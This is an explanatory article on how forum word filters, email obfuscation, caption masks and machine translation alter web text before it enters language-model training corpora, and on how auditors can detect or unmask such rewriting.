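# Automatic text rewriting by websites in language-model training data: how to find it, judge its effects and handle it

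## How a web page becomes training text, and where its words can change

Site-level rewriting is an automatic change that a website or its service provider makes to the words of a page before or while sending it out. Forum software swaps or hides listed words in users' posts. Security services replace email addresses with a fixed string, and translation systems publish whole sites in languages their authors never used. A language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web. Crawlers collect each page as the site sends it, so the corpus can include rewritten text, usually with no mark showing which words the author typed and which the site inserted.

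### One thread in two languages

Discourse, a company that makes forum software, runs its support forum on that software. In a thread there, *What is ■■■■■ and how does it work?*, a user asks why the word "troll" turned into five black squares in a post. Others answer that an administrator has probably put "troll" on a list of watched words, and the user concludes that "an admin is having fun with the system".

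In August 2026 a crawler stored the same thread in Japanese, at an address ending in ?tl=ja. The posts of *■■■■■とは何ですか、またどのように機能しますか?* are in the same order as the English ones and read like ordinary Japanese. The address is only weak evidence that they were machine-translated. In November 2025 a crawler had stored *What is ■■■■■ and how does it work?* at the thread's Arabic address, and in that copy only the counts of "likes" are in Arabic, while the posts are still in English. One likely reason is an unfinished backlog. According to Discourse's *Content Localization*, the manual for the translation feature, the software works through posts at a set hourly rate and by default skips any older than five days.

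The opposite also happens. The stored copy of Discourse's guide to watched words, *מדריך התייחסות למילות צפייה*, comes from an address with no language ending, but its title and a few replies are in Hebrew, while the guide itself is in English.

The Japanese copy is machine-translated, with a small chance that a person has edited it. Discourse (2026), which runs the forum, wrote in a blog post that the forum offers ten languages, including Japanese, and that every translation is AI-generated "with only an occasional human review step". The wording of the copy is consistent with this. One English post has the typo "numer" for "number", which the Japanese lacks. Another advises searching online for "profanity word block list". That phrase is also translated in the Japanese copy, so a reader who follows the advice will run a different search from the one the writer recommended.

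This site probably didn't add the black squares on the page. The word "troll" is readable in the first post, so the support forum's filter evidently doesn't block it, and the user seems to have copied the squares from another forum. A corpus search for black squares would find this page, but the squares are probably not evidence that this site rewrote anything. The site did make a different change, from English to Japanese, which left no unusual characters.

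### From the author's keyboard to the crawler

A post's words can first change when the site saves it. Brennan (2019), in *word_filters*, documents a filter for message-board software that scans posts "as they are submitted". One of his sample rules turns both "cat" and "car" into "dog". Once the site has saved "dog", no later step can recover whether the author wrote "cat", "car" or "dog".

Other software saves the original text and changes only the displayed version. Discourse stores each post in two database columns, "raw" for the unprocessed text and "cooked" for the processed text, according to a reply to Spirobel in *Help me understand*. Watched words take effect during processing. A reply in *Abusive words filter?* warns that a newly listed word affects old posts only after administrators "rebake" the posts, which rebuilds their HTML. Two crawls of an old thread can therefore differ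 even if no user edited it.

The same software may change words when it saves a post or when it displays one, depending on its version. In *Censored words not filtered from pop-up text*, a support thread for the forum program vBulletin, one user recalls that older versions censored words on saving. The version under discussion kept the original words in its database and replaced them with asterisks on display. Users discovered this because the preview that popped up over thread links still showed the swear words in full.

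A display rule can also change the stored text. One reply to Discourse's guide comes from a health forum whose administrators wanted to spell out medical abbreviations, so that "MGUS" would appear as "Monoclonal gammopathy of unknown significance (MGUS)". This worked when a post was first published, but whenever somebody edited the post, the rule ran again on its own output and nested another copy of the long name inside the brackets. Another user attributed this to a bug in the editor, and a fix followed. Much rewriting, like this example, has nothing to do with bad language.

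After the page leaves the site, a service that relays it may alter it. Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for websites, replaces email addresses in a page's HTML with the placeholder "[email protected]". Cloudflare's *Email Address Obfuscation* says that the feature is on by default when a customer signs up, and that a small script restores the address in a visitor's browser. A crawler that saves the HTML without running the script saves the placeholder. The site's own database still holds the address, so the owner could check it and find nothing wrong.

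Translation adds whole new pages. On a Discourse forum with translation switched on, the software sends each post to a language model once per language and saves the result for reuse. If the administrator also opens the translations to crawlers, each version gets its own address, and "hreflang" tags in the page's code link the versions. Discourse's *Building for Every Language* (2026) explains that the company modelled this approach on Reddit's translated pages, and that small language models made it practical. Putting 1,500 posts into four languages cost about $180 with Google's translation service and about $1.26 with a small language model, so a forum has little reason to translate only its best threads.

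These changes can accumulate. The black squares in the support thread appear unchanged in the Japanese copy, and a filter's replacement word would be translated as if the author had chosen it.

### From the crawl to the corpus

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The nonprofit that runs it has collected pages since 2008 and publishes a new crawl about once a month, according to its *About* page. It announced that the August 2026 crawl has 2.14 billion pages. It also cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), Baack stressed two limits that matter for any audit: the archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it, and some of the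 largest AI companies run their own crawlers, whose data outsiders cannot inspect.

Before training, builders run the raw archive through a cleaning pipeline, a fixed sequence of extraction, language identification, quality rules and deduplication. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents in unusual detail a pipeline that turned 96 crawls into a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

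Extraction takes the main text out of a page's HTML code. Common Crawl offers both the server's full response and plain text that has already been extracted. Penedo and colleagues found that this plain text kept too much boilerplate and too many menus, so they ran their own extraction program on the full HTML, and models trained on the result did better than models trained on the ready-made text. Extraction removes most of the evidence an auditor could use, including the tags that link a translated page to its versions in other languages and the icon Discourse uses to mark a translated post, because these are in the HTML code and not in the extracted text.

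Next, a classifier estimates the page's language. FineWeb kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. That rule would drop the Japanese copy of the support thread, though someone building a Japanese dataset would want it. It would also let in text that the site had translated into good English from another language.

Quality rules then discard lines or documents that do not look like natural prose. The usual template is C4, a much-used English corpus from 2019. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists its rules, which drop lines without closing punctuation or with fewer than three words, pages with fewer than five sentences, and any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Builders still use such filters. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a new German model, describes a version with translated keywords, German stop words (very common words such as articles) and adjusted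 word lengths.

Deduplication removes near-copies. FineWeb's method breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words, compares compact fingerprints of those runs, and keeps one document from each group that is at least roughly 75% alike. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each monthly crawl separately because deduplicating all 96 crawls together produced worse models. A page that appears in many crawls can therefore enter the corpus many times, along with any altered words.

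Finally, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. The model's input no longer contains HTML, and no step has compared the words with what the author typed.

### What counts, and three ways to sort it

A corpus contains many altered or odd words that no website put there, and the corpus builders' own filters are one source. Most filters only delete text, but some replace it. *Dolma* (2024), on an open corpus of three trillion tokens, describes rules that find personal information, which the builders can then remove or replace with a special token. Their test models performed the same either way, which they attribute to the tiny share of text involved. The builders wrote those rules themselves and still had the unaltered text, whereas when a website rewrites text, someone else wrote the rule and the original may be gone.

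Writers also disguise words deliberately. In *WTH is wrong with ■■■■■■■?*, a forum discussion of word filters, one user recalls that players of the online game Wizard101 typed "crop" for "crap" to get round its filter. People also write "help [at] cloudflare [dot] com" to keep spammers away. An auditor who changes such text back to the usual spelling is altering what a person wrote. A player's "crop" and a filter's "crop" would look identical in a single sentence, but the difference should show across a whole host (one website or subdomain), since people, unlike a filter, are inconsistent.

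Random typing errors, like the "numer" in the support thread, are the easiest to recognize because they follow no rule and the correct spelling usually appears nearby.

Some of the remaining changes are visible in the text, such as black squares and "[email protected]", but a real-word substitution such as "dog" for "cat" is not, because it leaves an ordinary word in an ordinary-looking sentence. One program may offer both kinds. *Censoring user-generated content*, from the manual for XenForo, another forum program, explains that a censored "dogmatic" becomes eight asterisks by default, but the administrator can instead have every "dog" replaced with "canine". Discourse's guide describes a third possibility, in which a rule with a blank replacement deletes the word. Translation can be just as hard to see. In Discourse's example, a user opened a post by apologising for writing in German, and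 English readers see the apology in clean English.

Whether the original text can be recovered from the raw HTML depends on how it was changed. An email address replaced by Cloudflare's placeholder can be recovered, because the page's code still holds it in encoded form, with the key beside it. *An Analysis of Cloudflare's Email Address Obfuscation* gives a few lines of code that decode it. In the stored copy of that article, the placeholder has replaced the sample address, including where the decoded result should appear. A word changed on saving normally cannot be recovered. A word masked on display may survive in the forum's database, but someone who has only the crawl cannot retrieve it. The original of a translated page is at another URL, so recovery depends on whether the crawler fetched that page too.

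The last distinction is between random and systematic change. A word filter makes the same change every time its rule applies, so the damage is concentrated on certain hosts and topics. The health forum's rule changed every new post that mentioned MGUS and no others. Discourse allows up to 2,000 words for each type of action, which is enough to alter a subject's vocabulary on one site while barely changing a corpus-wide average. Translation is systematic in a looser sense. The same system handles every post, but it may translate one word differently in different sentences, so there is often no single substitution to look for.

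The table sets out the main kinds. "Trace" means what remains in the extracted text unless the cell mentions the address or the HTML.

| Kind of rewriting | Example | Trace | Original in the raw HTML? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-word substitution | "cat" becomes "dog" (Brennan) | None in one sentence; the same odd word across a host | Normally no |
| Deletion | A listed word vanishes (Discourse) | At most a gap in the grammar | Normally no |
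| Expansion | "MGUS" gains its full name (Discourse) | Identical long phrases, sometimes nested | The abbreviation stays in the text |
| Masking | "dogmatic" becomes eight asterisks (XenForo) | A run of symbols, here as long as the word | Normally no |
| Placeholder | An email address becomes "[email protected]" (Cloudflare) | A fixed string | Yes, encoded |
| Machine-translation layer | The "troll" thread in Japanese (Discourse) | Often none; sometimes a language ending in the address and hreflang tags in the HTML | No, but often at another address |

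## Recognising words replaced by forum filters

A word filter is a list of rules, each with a pattern to look for and a replacement. Brennan documents the filter in vichan, a program for running imageboards (forums built around pictures). Each vichan rule is one line of the configuration. The simplest is `array('cat', 'dog')`, which changes "cat" to "dog" in each post before the software saves it.

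Discourse administrators fill in a form or upload a table instead. One sample row in Discourse's *Watched Words Reference Guide* is "colour,color", which would Americanise that spelling throughout a forum. An auditor who noticed that "colour" never appeared there would probably conclude that the users were American. The replacement can be up to 100 characters long, so it may be a phrase, and administrators can allow it to contain HTML formatting. This formatting would mark the inserted words in the raw page, but extraction removes it.

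### How the software matches a word

The same filter entry matches different text in different forum programs. According to the vBulletin manual, listing "dog" makes the software replace those three letters wherever they occur, so "dogma" becomes "\*\*\*ma". Putting the word in curly braces restricts the match to the exact word. In XenForo, "dog" matches only the whole word unless the administrator adds an asterisk, which stands for any text.

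| Entry in the list | "dog" | "dogma" | "dug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| vBulletin: `dog` | changes | changes in part | stays |
| vBulletin: `{dog}` | changes | stays | stays |
| XenForo: `dog` | changes | stays | stays |
| XenForo: `dog*` | changes | changes entirely | stays |
| XenForo: `d*g` | changes | stays | changes |

XenForo replaces all the text that a filter entry matches, not only the letters the administrator typed. If the entry is `dog*` and the replacement is "canine", "a dogmatic teacher" should become "a canine teacher", which is nonsense but contains no misspelling.

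Discourse also matches whole words by default. One user found that the entry "test" matched in "你 test 好" but not in "你test好", which has no spaces. Another replied that a looser default would make a filter for "ass" catch "passkey", and suggested the wildcard entry `*test*` instead. Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so administrators of forums in those languages need wildcard entries, which produce more false matches.

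Regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, allow finer control. A separate Discourse guide gives the example `(t|7)hr(3|e)(4|a)d`, which matches eight spellings, including "thread", "thr3ad" and "7hread". Even an auditor who worked out this rule could not tell which spelling a user had typed. Regular expressions are also easy to get wrong. The guide says `threads?\S+` matches "thread" and "threads" but not "threaded". Under the usual rules of the notation, it does match "threaded", and it misses "thread" when a space follows. An auditor should therefore work out a rule from its results rather than from what the administrator probably intended.

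Rules also interfere with each other. In *The S****horpe Effect and XMB*, a post on the support forum for XMB, another forum program, flushedpancake (2025) complained that the entry for "shite" never worked because the entry for "shit" had already changed the first four letters. A list can also change by accident. When a Discourse administrator downloads a list, the file doesn't record which rules are case-sensitive, so uploading it again makes every rule ignore case. A rule that expanded "IT" to "information technology" would then start changing the word "it".

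### One sentence, two rules

Take the sentence "Our cat had a CAT scan, which was an education for the other cats", and a rule that replaces "cat" with "dog" and ignores capitals. A substring rule, which matches the letters anywhere, produces:

> Our dog had a dog scan, which was an edudogion for the other dogs.

A word-boundary rule matches only if the letters begin and end at the edges of a word. In a regular expression the administrator writes it as `\bcat\b`, and it produces:

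> Our dog had a dog scan, which was an education for the other cats.

The second rule leaves "education" unchanged. It still changes the scan, because it matches the word whether it refers to a medical machine or an animal, and it no longer matches the plural. The administrator could add the plural with `\bcats?\b`, but then the sentence would end with "the other dog".

The second rule is clearly better for the forum's readers but worse for an auditor. The first output contains "edudogion", which is in no dictionary and reveals the rule, since hardly any word but "education" fits. The second output contains only ordinary words, and its one oddity, the dog scan, could be a joke.

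Programmers call this kind of false match the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. In April 1996, the internet provider AOL's profanity filter prevented the town's residents from opening accounts. A filter that replaces text, rather than only blocking it as AOL's did, can make the same mistake and leave the result on a public page.

Matching only whole words does not help when the word itself has an innocent meaning. In Coding Horror's *Obscenity Filters*, the programmer Jeff Atwood gives the bird name "Great Tits" as a counterexample and argues that using such a filter is "tantamount to admitting failure before you've even started". Surnames cause the same problem. In June 2008 the news site OneNewsNow, which automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual", ran an Associated Press story that called the sprinter Tyson Gay "Tyson Homosexual".

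Word boundaries can also fail outside English. Discourse's guide warns that `\b(ü|ue)ber\b` does not work for the German word "Über", because parts of the matching code cannot handle letters such as "ü". It recommends a pattern that requires a space or the start of the text before the word. That pattern would miss "Über" after an opening bracket or quotation mark, so a filter using it would change the word in some sentences but not in others.

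### What saving and display leave for a crawler

Some filters, such as vichan's, replace words when a post is saved, so posts older than the rule keep the original word. Others replace words when a page is displayed, so a new rule changes the word throughout the archive at once, and even old posts differ between crawls made before and after the rule. An auditor with several crawls of one thread can use this difference to work out which method the site used.

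Discourse falls between the two, because old posts change only when an administrator rebuilds them. A reply in *Applying Watched Words to existing posts* mentions a menu option for rebuilding a single post. One thread may therefore have the old word in some posts and the replacement in others, with no pattern that the post dates explain.

Display rules sometimes leave the original word visible. For example, pop-up previews on the vBulletin forum showed uncensored swear words, and if the preview text was in the page's HTML, a crawler would have saved it along with the censored post. Display rules can also cause the original to be lost. In *Censored words not filtered from pop-up text*, a moderator reports seeing asterisks when opening a post for editing, and another user replies that this would be a separate bug. If a moderator saved a post in that state, the asterisks would presumably overwrite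 the original.

If a filter changes posts when they are saved, collecting them through the site's programming interface instead of its web pages does not recover the original words. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 134.5 million posts collected this way from the politics board of 4chan, a large imageboard. The paper describes each record as containing "the text provided by the poster", but the record contains the text 4chan returned, which any filter that ran at submission would already have changed.

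4chan's moderators have reportedly used filters for fun or to annoy people. The usual account is that around 2005 they set the site to replace "Wapanese", an insult for Westerners obsessed with Japan, with "weeaboo", a nonsense word from a comic strip. This account comes from websites about internet slang, not from 4chan. If it is right, the filter popularised a word that people now type themselves. Changing every "weeaboo" back to "Wapanese" would therefore mostly corrupt good text.

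### Yahoo Mail and "medireview"

The best-documented real-word substitutions come from email. In 2001 Yahoo began changing words in messages to its free mail service to stop attackers from hiding programs in them. It changed words that are also commands or names in scripting languages such as JavaScript, which browsers run. *Seven Words You Can't Say on Yahoo* (2002) lists all seven rules. Three substituted another word, changing "eval" to "review", "mocha" to "espresso" and "expression" to "statement". The other four only added a hyphen, as in "java-script".

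Yahoo changed only HTML messages, but it changed their visible text as well as their code. Its rules ignored word boundaries, so "medieval" became "medireview", "evaluate" became "reviewuate" and "retrieval" became "retrireview". According to CBS News' *Yahoo! Can Make You Seem Like Yo-Yo*, Yahoo confirmed that it had been changing words but declined to list them. By then, a test message containing "evaluate" and "mocha" arrived unaltered.

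The damage reached the web when people copied text out of their email. *Seven Words You Can't Say on Yahoo* found a New York Times book review, reprinted on another site, that contained the phrase "medireview chronology is very hard to pin down". The word also appeared in university course descriptions, scholarly papers and bibliographies. Farber (2002), in *Yahoo's editing word corruption*, passed on a count from the British newsletter NTK, dated 12 July 2002, in which a Google search found "medireview" 1,150 times on more than 640 sites. People had begun asking where the word came from and whether it meant something subtly different from "medieval".

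Search-engine counts like these are rough. On 1 August, *Seven Words You Can't Say on Yahoo* reported about 1,100 websites, which is close to NTK's figure for separate instances and may be the same count described differently. CBS News reported thousands of results for "medireview" and "reviewuate", but by then the results must have included news of the mistake as well as examples of it. NTK's count comes from a single search of one index, but it is probably the most useful of the three because it is the earliest and separates sites from instances.

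None of these counts covers "espresso" or "statement". A search for "espresso" also returns ordinary pages about coffee, and nothing on a page shows whether its author wrote "mocha". If Yahoo's rule had put a thousand false espressos among a million real ones, an auditor would have to read about a thousand pages to come across a false one. "Medireview" could be counted only because Yahoo's filter also replaced strings inside longer words. If it had replaced only whole words, "medieval" would have survived, and the other swaps might have gone unnoticed for longer. As it was, they ran for over a year before the newsletters reported them, although a mailing list on computer risks had described them in March 2001.

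Yahoo's rules ignored grammar, which left one small clue when the replacement was a real word. For example, "an expression of interest" must have arrived as "an statement of interest". Writing "an" before a consonant is a common typing error, but it is worth checking when it recurs before the same word.

Looking for odd words that cluster on one host works poorly in the Yahoo case, because the filter was at the mail service and the altered text ended up on hundreds of unrelated sites, often with a single instance on each. An auditor would do better to start from the odd word and look for other changes near it. A page containing "medireview" has probably passed through Yahoo Mail, so any "statement" or "espresso" on the same page is suspect.

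### "Clbuttic" and the trouble with counting

Some filters replace "ass" with "butt" and "tit" with "breast". If they also match these strings inside longer words, "classic" becomes "clbuttic" and "constitution" becomes "consbreastution". *More clbuttic idiocy from lexical censors on the web*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, repeats the Daily Telegraph's counts of Google hits for such words. "Consbreastution" had the most, at 5,120. "Clbuttic" had 3,810, and "Buttociated Press" had 1,450.

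The same post then retracts most of this. A reader, Roger Lustig, went through the results for "clbuttic" and found that the total fell to about 200 by the second page. Nearly all of those came from one sentence about a "clbuttic mistake" by Apple. The rest of the apparent total consisted of duplicates, jokes, and people writing about the error. Language Log also warns about an older story that seems never to have happened, in which a newspaper's software printed that a budget was back "in the African American" instead of "in the black".

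Atwood accepts on Coding Horror that the error is over-reported and fairly rare on the open web, but the first page of his search results included a question on a bluegrass music site about whether "Dueling Banjos" counts as "blue grbutt". That looks like a real filter error, because nobody there was discussing filters.

So these filters existed, but the totals are almost useless for estimating how much text they damaged. The totals have surely become even less reliable since, because every retelling adds hits, including the Language Log and Coding Horror posts. Someone searching a corpus for "clbuttic" should read the matching sentences and count the distinct ones on distinct hosts before reporting a number.

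### From the easiest to the hardest to find

Non-words such as "clbuttic" are the easiest to recognise. A dictionary check will flag them, but it will also flag typing errors, names and slang. An auditor can separate the filtered words from the rest by reversing a suspected replacement rule. For example, changing "butt" back to "ass" turns "pbuttport" and "buttbuttinate", two of the Telegraph's examples, into "passport" and "assassinate". If the same reversal repairs several different non-words on one host, typing errors are an unlikely cause.

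Broken links are rarer, but they can be very good evidence. For example, flushedpancake posted a link to a YouTube video whose ID contained a five-letter word that can mean "female dog". XMB's filter replaced the word with four asterisks, leaving `****-5yGrk`, which broke the link. A developer put the word back, but the address was still invalid. The user explained that YouTube IDs are case-sensitive and that the original had a capital B and a capital T. The developer also doubted that any rule on the forum would replace a five-letter word with four asterisks. But the ID's length supports the user's account, since YouTube IDs have 11 characters and the damaged one has ten.

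A filter that swaps real words could break an address in the same way. If a dead link works again when the auditor changes "dog" back to "cat", that is close to proof that a filter made the swap, because an address either works or does not. The test depends on the forum software, however. Discourse deliberately leaves links unchanged when it replaces words, and a user in *Censored words are not censored in URLs* thinks it also exempts them from censoring by design. A link's address on a Discourse forum may therefore still contain a word that the filter removed from the surrounding text, if extraction kept the address.

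Replacements that are themselves real words are the hardest to recognise. They pass a spelling check, usually leave the sentence grammatical, and are common in unaltered text, so a reader can often explain any single example without assuming a filter. Evidence has to come from another copy of the same text, a grammatical error, or a statistical comparison of the host's vocabulary with that of similar sites. The comparison needs a fair amount of text, and a small forum with one unusual rule may never provide enough.

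### Article spinners and "tortured phrases"

Real-word substitution is easier to detect when readers know which words to expect. Article spinners are programs that replace words in a text with synonyms, often to disguise plagiarism. A person runs the spinner before publishing, so the website isn't doing the rewriting, but the effect on the words is similar and researchers have measured it much more thoroughly.

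*Tortured phrases* (2021), by Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, describes scientific papers in which someone had replaced established terms word by word, turning "workflow engine" into "work process motor". *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) gives the example "convolutional brain organization", a combination of real words that no specialist would use for "convolutional neural network".

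In May 2021 Cabanac and his colleagues searched the literature for 30 such phrases. Their online list, the Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*, later grew to 6,545. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) reports that the site had flagged 11,945 papers by 2023. By February 2025 more than 18,000 articles had at least five different tortured phrases each, and journals had retracted only 2,900 of them. Part of the growth in these counts comes from the longer list, so it doesn't measure how fast spinning spread. In a database of roughly 130 million articles, 18,000 is about one in 7,000, but that rate isn't direct evidence about forums or the rest of the web.

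The list also shows why a simple reverse rule can't repair spun text. The spinners turned "data mining" into "information mining" but "information gain" into "data gain", swapping the same two words in both directions. They also changed "image recognition" to "image acknowledgment" in some places and "picture recognition" in others. A forum filter normally makes the same change every time, so someone who has worked out its rule at least knows what to look for.

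A single phrase is often weak evidence. The entry with the most matches retrieves 38,686 papers that contain both "surface region" and "surface area". Many of these are presumably legitimate, since a materials scientist may need both terms. The 2021 paper noted that "enormous information", a common distortion of "big data", can also be legitimate, and the Screener now lists that phrase separately as merely suspect. Requiring five different phrases, as in the count of 18,000, is much safer.

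Two programs that search for the same phrases can flag different articles. *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* (Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues) compares the Screener, which queries a commercial database, with a new program that searches the text of each article directly, using articles published by Hindawi from 2020 to 2022. The Screener had flagged 3,371 of the articles available to both programs. The new program flagged 1,948 of those, or 58%, and another 507 that the Screener had not.

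Clausse and colleagues then checked the top 200 results. The Screener was wrong in 48, mostly because of how the database indexes special characters and figures. The new program had missed something in 52, partly because it skipped tables, figures and references. The remaining 100 counted as correct because both programs found listed phrases in the same article, which is a weaker standard than a person confirming that someone had used a spinner. The 200 were not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the other results.

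### Filters without a list

Games platforms have long used word filters in chat. Roblox, one of the largest, announced in *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) that an AI system now rephrases profanity in messages between players, where earlier filters showed a row of hash signs. In Roblox's example, "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!". The company says the system will not always rephrase things perfectly, but gives no error rate. It eventually aims to remove the hash signs entirely.

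Everyone in the chat sees a notice when the system rephrases a message, but the notice would be lost if somebody copied only the message to a web page. Little of this text is likely to reach a training corpus at present, because Roblox limits the feature to in-game chat between age-checked users, which an ordinary web crawler cannot access. But a public forum could adopt the same method. Its output would depend on the context of each message, so the same swear word might become one phrase in one post and vanish from the next. The usual search for one odd word repeated across a host would then find little, and without the original messages an auditor would have no fixed rule to reconstruct.

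## Recognising masked words and placeholders

Masked words are easier to find than replaced ones, since a search for asterisks, black squares or "[email protected]" will turn up most of them. Working out who hid the word is harder. A website may have done it automatically, the writer may have typed the asterisks, or the people who built the corpus may have removed a name or address before releasing the text. An auditor who counts every mask will therefore overstate how much text websites rewrote.

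### Site, writer or corpus builder

| Sign | Site or its service provider | Writer | Corpus builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the mask occurs | Throughout a host, or on many sites that use one service | Scattered among some people's posts | On hosts of every kind |
| Form | One fixed string, or one symbol repeated | Varies, even for the same word | A fixed string or tag, usually documented |
| Length | Equals the hidden word's, or never changes | Often wrong by a character or two | Never depends on the hidden word |
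| Already in the raw HTML? | Yes | Yes | No |

An auditor can find the corpus builders' changes by comparing the corpus with the raw HTML. If the crawled page contains an address and the corpus has a placeholder in the same spot, the builders put the placeholder there. Masks added by the site and masks typed by the writer are both already in the HTML, so to tell them apart the auditor has to compare different people's text on the same host.

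In *Beyond "[at]"*, Huang, Li and Liu (2026) made such a comparison for email addresses on computer scientists' homepages. They found an address for 17,712 scholars, of whom 53.8% gave it in plain text. Another 23.5% used substitutes such as "[at]", and 18.6% relied on the page's code, such as a link or a script. The remaining 4.1% described the address in words, as in "my last name, then the at sign".

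Pairs of scholars whose pages were on the same host used the same one of these four methods 67.9% of the time. The figure was 38.8% for pairs at the same institution but on different hosts, hardly more than the 38.1% for random pairs. The website therefore matters far more than the employer, as one would expect if page templates and site-wide services do much of the hiding.

Most hosts had both plain and hidden addresses. Among hosts with at least four scholars, 34.2% had only one kind, compared with 13.0% when Huang and colleagues shuffled the labels within institutions. A university server may hold both template pages and pages written by hand, so a few plain addresses on a host do not rule out a site-level cause for the hidden ones.

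Some ways of disguising an email address are too unusual to come from a template. A few scholars wrote theirs as a shell command or a formula, or spelled it with emoji. Others replaced the at sign with the French "chez" or the Dutch "apestaartje". One trick was to insert hidden words such as "[CTRL-C is disabled]", so that anyone who copied the address got a wrong one. An extraction program that ignores the page's styling could presumably pick up the hidden words too.

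### What the length of a mask reveals

Like XenForo's default asterisks, Discourse's black squares seem to stand for one character each. The title of *WTH is wrong with ■■■■■■■?* has seven squares, which hide the word "Belgium". Somebody had added the word to the forum's censored list, partly to test the feature and partly as a joke about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which "Belgium" is an extremely rude word. A reader can work out the hidden word because one user suggests censoring "Belgian" too.

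A program that assumes every mask hides a swear word would do badly here. If it looked for a seven-letter English profanity, it might well choose "bastard", and nothing in the squares would rule that out.

The chat filter on the game shop Steam replaces offending words with "\*\*\*" or "♥♥♥", according to PC Gamer's *Steam's new chat filter lets you customise what words you see*. PC Gamer's *Steam introduces customizable chat filtering* reports that Valve, which runs Steam, already censored profanity and slurs in public user reviews and forums when it introduced this filter for private chat. A copy of Valve's explanation on TechPowerUp also mentions user comments. Censored reviews presumably contain similar symbols.

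In a post on Steam's own forum, *Steam Profanity Filter for cross platform play title*, a game developer complains that Steam's filter catches one English word in his game but misses another. The forum has replaced the first word with six hearts and the second with four, so readers cannot see which word the filter misses. The different lengths suggest one heart per letter, but two examples with unknown originals are not enough to confirm this. The developer also typed five asterisks to show what players see in place of the six-heart word. A count of masks in the post would therefore mix the forum's hearts with the developer's asterisks.

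Other filters replace every blocked word with the same string, so the string's length gives no clue to the original word. On a forum run by the measuring-equipment maker National Instruments, Bohrer (2016) asked about an enemy of "\*\*bleep\*\* Tracy". Another user explained that the filter ignores context and had removed the comic-strip detective's first name, Dick. Anyone who knows the comic can restore the name from "Tracy", but elsewhere on the forum the same string could stand for any blocked word. Bohrer also joked about a "\*\*Bleep\*\*-ometer", apparently typing the string himself, and the capital letter is the only visible difference between his version and the filter's.

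### Captions that hide words nobody said

By default, YouTube's automatic captioning also replaces potentially inappropriate words with a fixed mask, "[ \_\_ ]", according to YouTube's *Use automatic captioning*. The setting does not affect captions that a person has edited. Automatic captions can enter a text corpus when somebody downloads them or pastes a transcript onto a web page, so this mask in running text is a good sign that the words came from speech recognition.

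YouTube introduced the mask partly because its software mistranscribes speech. *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022) examined machine transcripts of children's videos and found 330 taboo words in YouTube's transcripts and 386 in those from Amazon's transcription service. Some of these words have innocent uses, so the researchers picked out 16 that are plainly unsuitable for children. Nearly one video in ten had at least one of the 16 in YouTube's or Amazon's transcript. Amazon's software gives each word a confidence score, and many of the taboo words had high scores, so discarding low-confidence words would not have removed them.

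A "[ \_\_ ]" in a caption may therefore stand for "beach" or another harmless word. A repair program that inserted the most likely swear word would restore the software's mistake, and only the audio could show what the speaker said. The rate of one in ten applies to children's videos, where nearly all swear words in the captions must be errors. In videos for adults, a larger share of the masks probably hides real swearing.

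### Wykop's fixed string and its users' own masks

The best-described mixture of site and user masking comes from Wykop.pl, a Polish site for sharing and discussing news. Okulska, Głąbińska and colleagues (2023) worked with the site to build *BAN-PL*, a dataset of 691,662 posts and comments, half of them harmful and half neutral. Moderators had removed the 345,831 harmful items and flagged 148,386 of them as hatred, violence or personal attacks. The other 197,445 came from a vaguer category, "inappropriate", and a trained classifier judged them harmful. The neutral items came from the site's main page, where they had stayed up for at least 48 hours.

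The first release of *BAN PL* (Kołos, Okulska and colleagues, 2024) has 24,000 items, split evenly between two classes. People checked each item by hand to make sure it no longer identified anybody. The project's repository includes scripts for cleaning the text and unmasking profanities.

Profanities in the dataset take three forms. Some users typed them in full. Wykop's own system replaced others with the string "#!$%@?", whatever the length of the original word. In other cases, users disguised a word to get it past the filter. Okulska and colleagues illustrate the disguises with harmless English words:

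- Symbols or digits take the place of letters, as in `fl0w3r`, `flow**` or `fl*%#$$r` for "flower".
- A letter that sounds similar replaces the usual spelling, as in "duq" for "duck".
- The writer adds or drops a character, as in `coff*e` for "coffee".
- Spaces split the word, as in "c o f f e e".

The length of a user's mask is unreliable. In these examples, `flow**` has six characters, like "flower", but `fl*%#$$r` has eight.

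Users also disguise words that no filter would block. Some write "p0lska" for Poland or "r0sjanie" for Russians, which Okulska and colleagues suspect expresses contempt. Others deliberately misspell "chłop" (man) as "huop". Correcting these spellings would remove part of what the writer meant, and the researchers warn against it.

### Unmasking a word step by step

The unmasking procedure has two stages. The first handles words with letters hidden behind random symbols:

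1. The program finds the masked words.
2. It takes from a dictionary of profanities every word that fits the visible letters.
3. It compares the masked word with each candidate, taking the symbols into account, and chooses the most similar.

The second stage handles words in which a sign or another letter stands for the right one:

1. The program looks for common stand-ins such as "@", "3", "$" and "q".
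2. It swaps them back to letters and keeps the results that occur in the dictionary of FastText, a widely used language tool.
3. If several results are real words, it chooses one at random, because it cannot judge which fits the sentence.

For example, a program might try to recover `cr*p` using an invented dictionary of "crap", "crud" and "damn". The asterisk marks the word as masked. Only "crap" starts with "cr" and ends with "p", so the program chooses it. In a general English dictionary, "crop" and "crisp" would also match, although "crisp" is one letter too long. The program finds a single match largely because its dictionary contains only profanities, and the same restriction would make it fail on "Belgium".

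If the writer had typed `cr**`, "crap" and "crud" would fit equally well. "cr4p" would go to the second stage, where changing "4" to "a" gives one real word. But "fa1l" is ambiguous because "1" can stand for "i" or "l". The program would pick "fail" or "fall" at random, and would be right about half the time if the two words were equally common.

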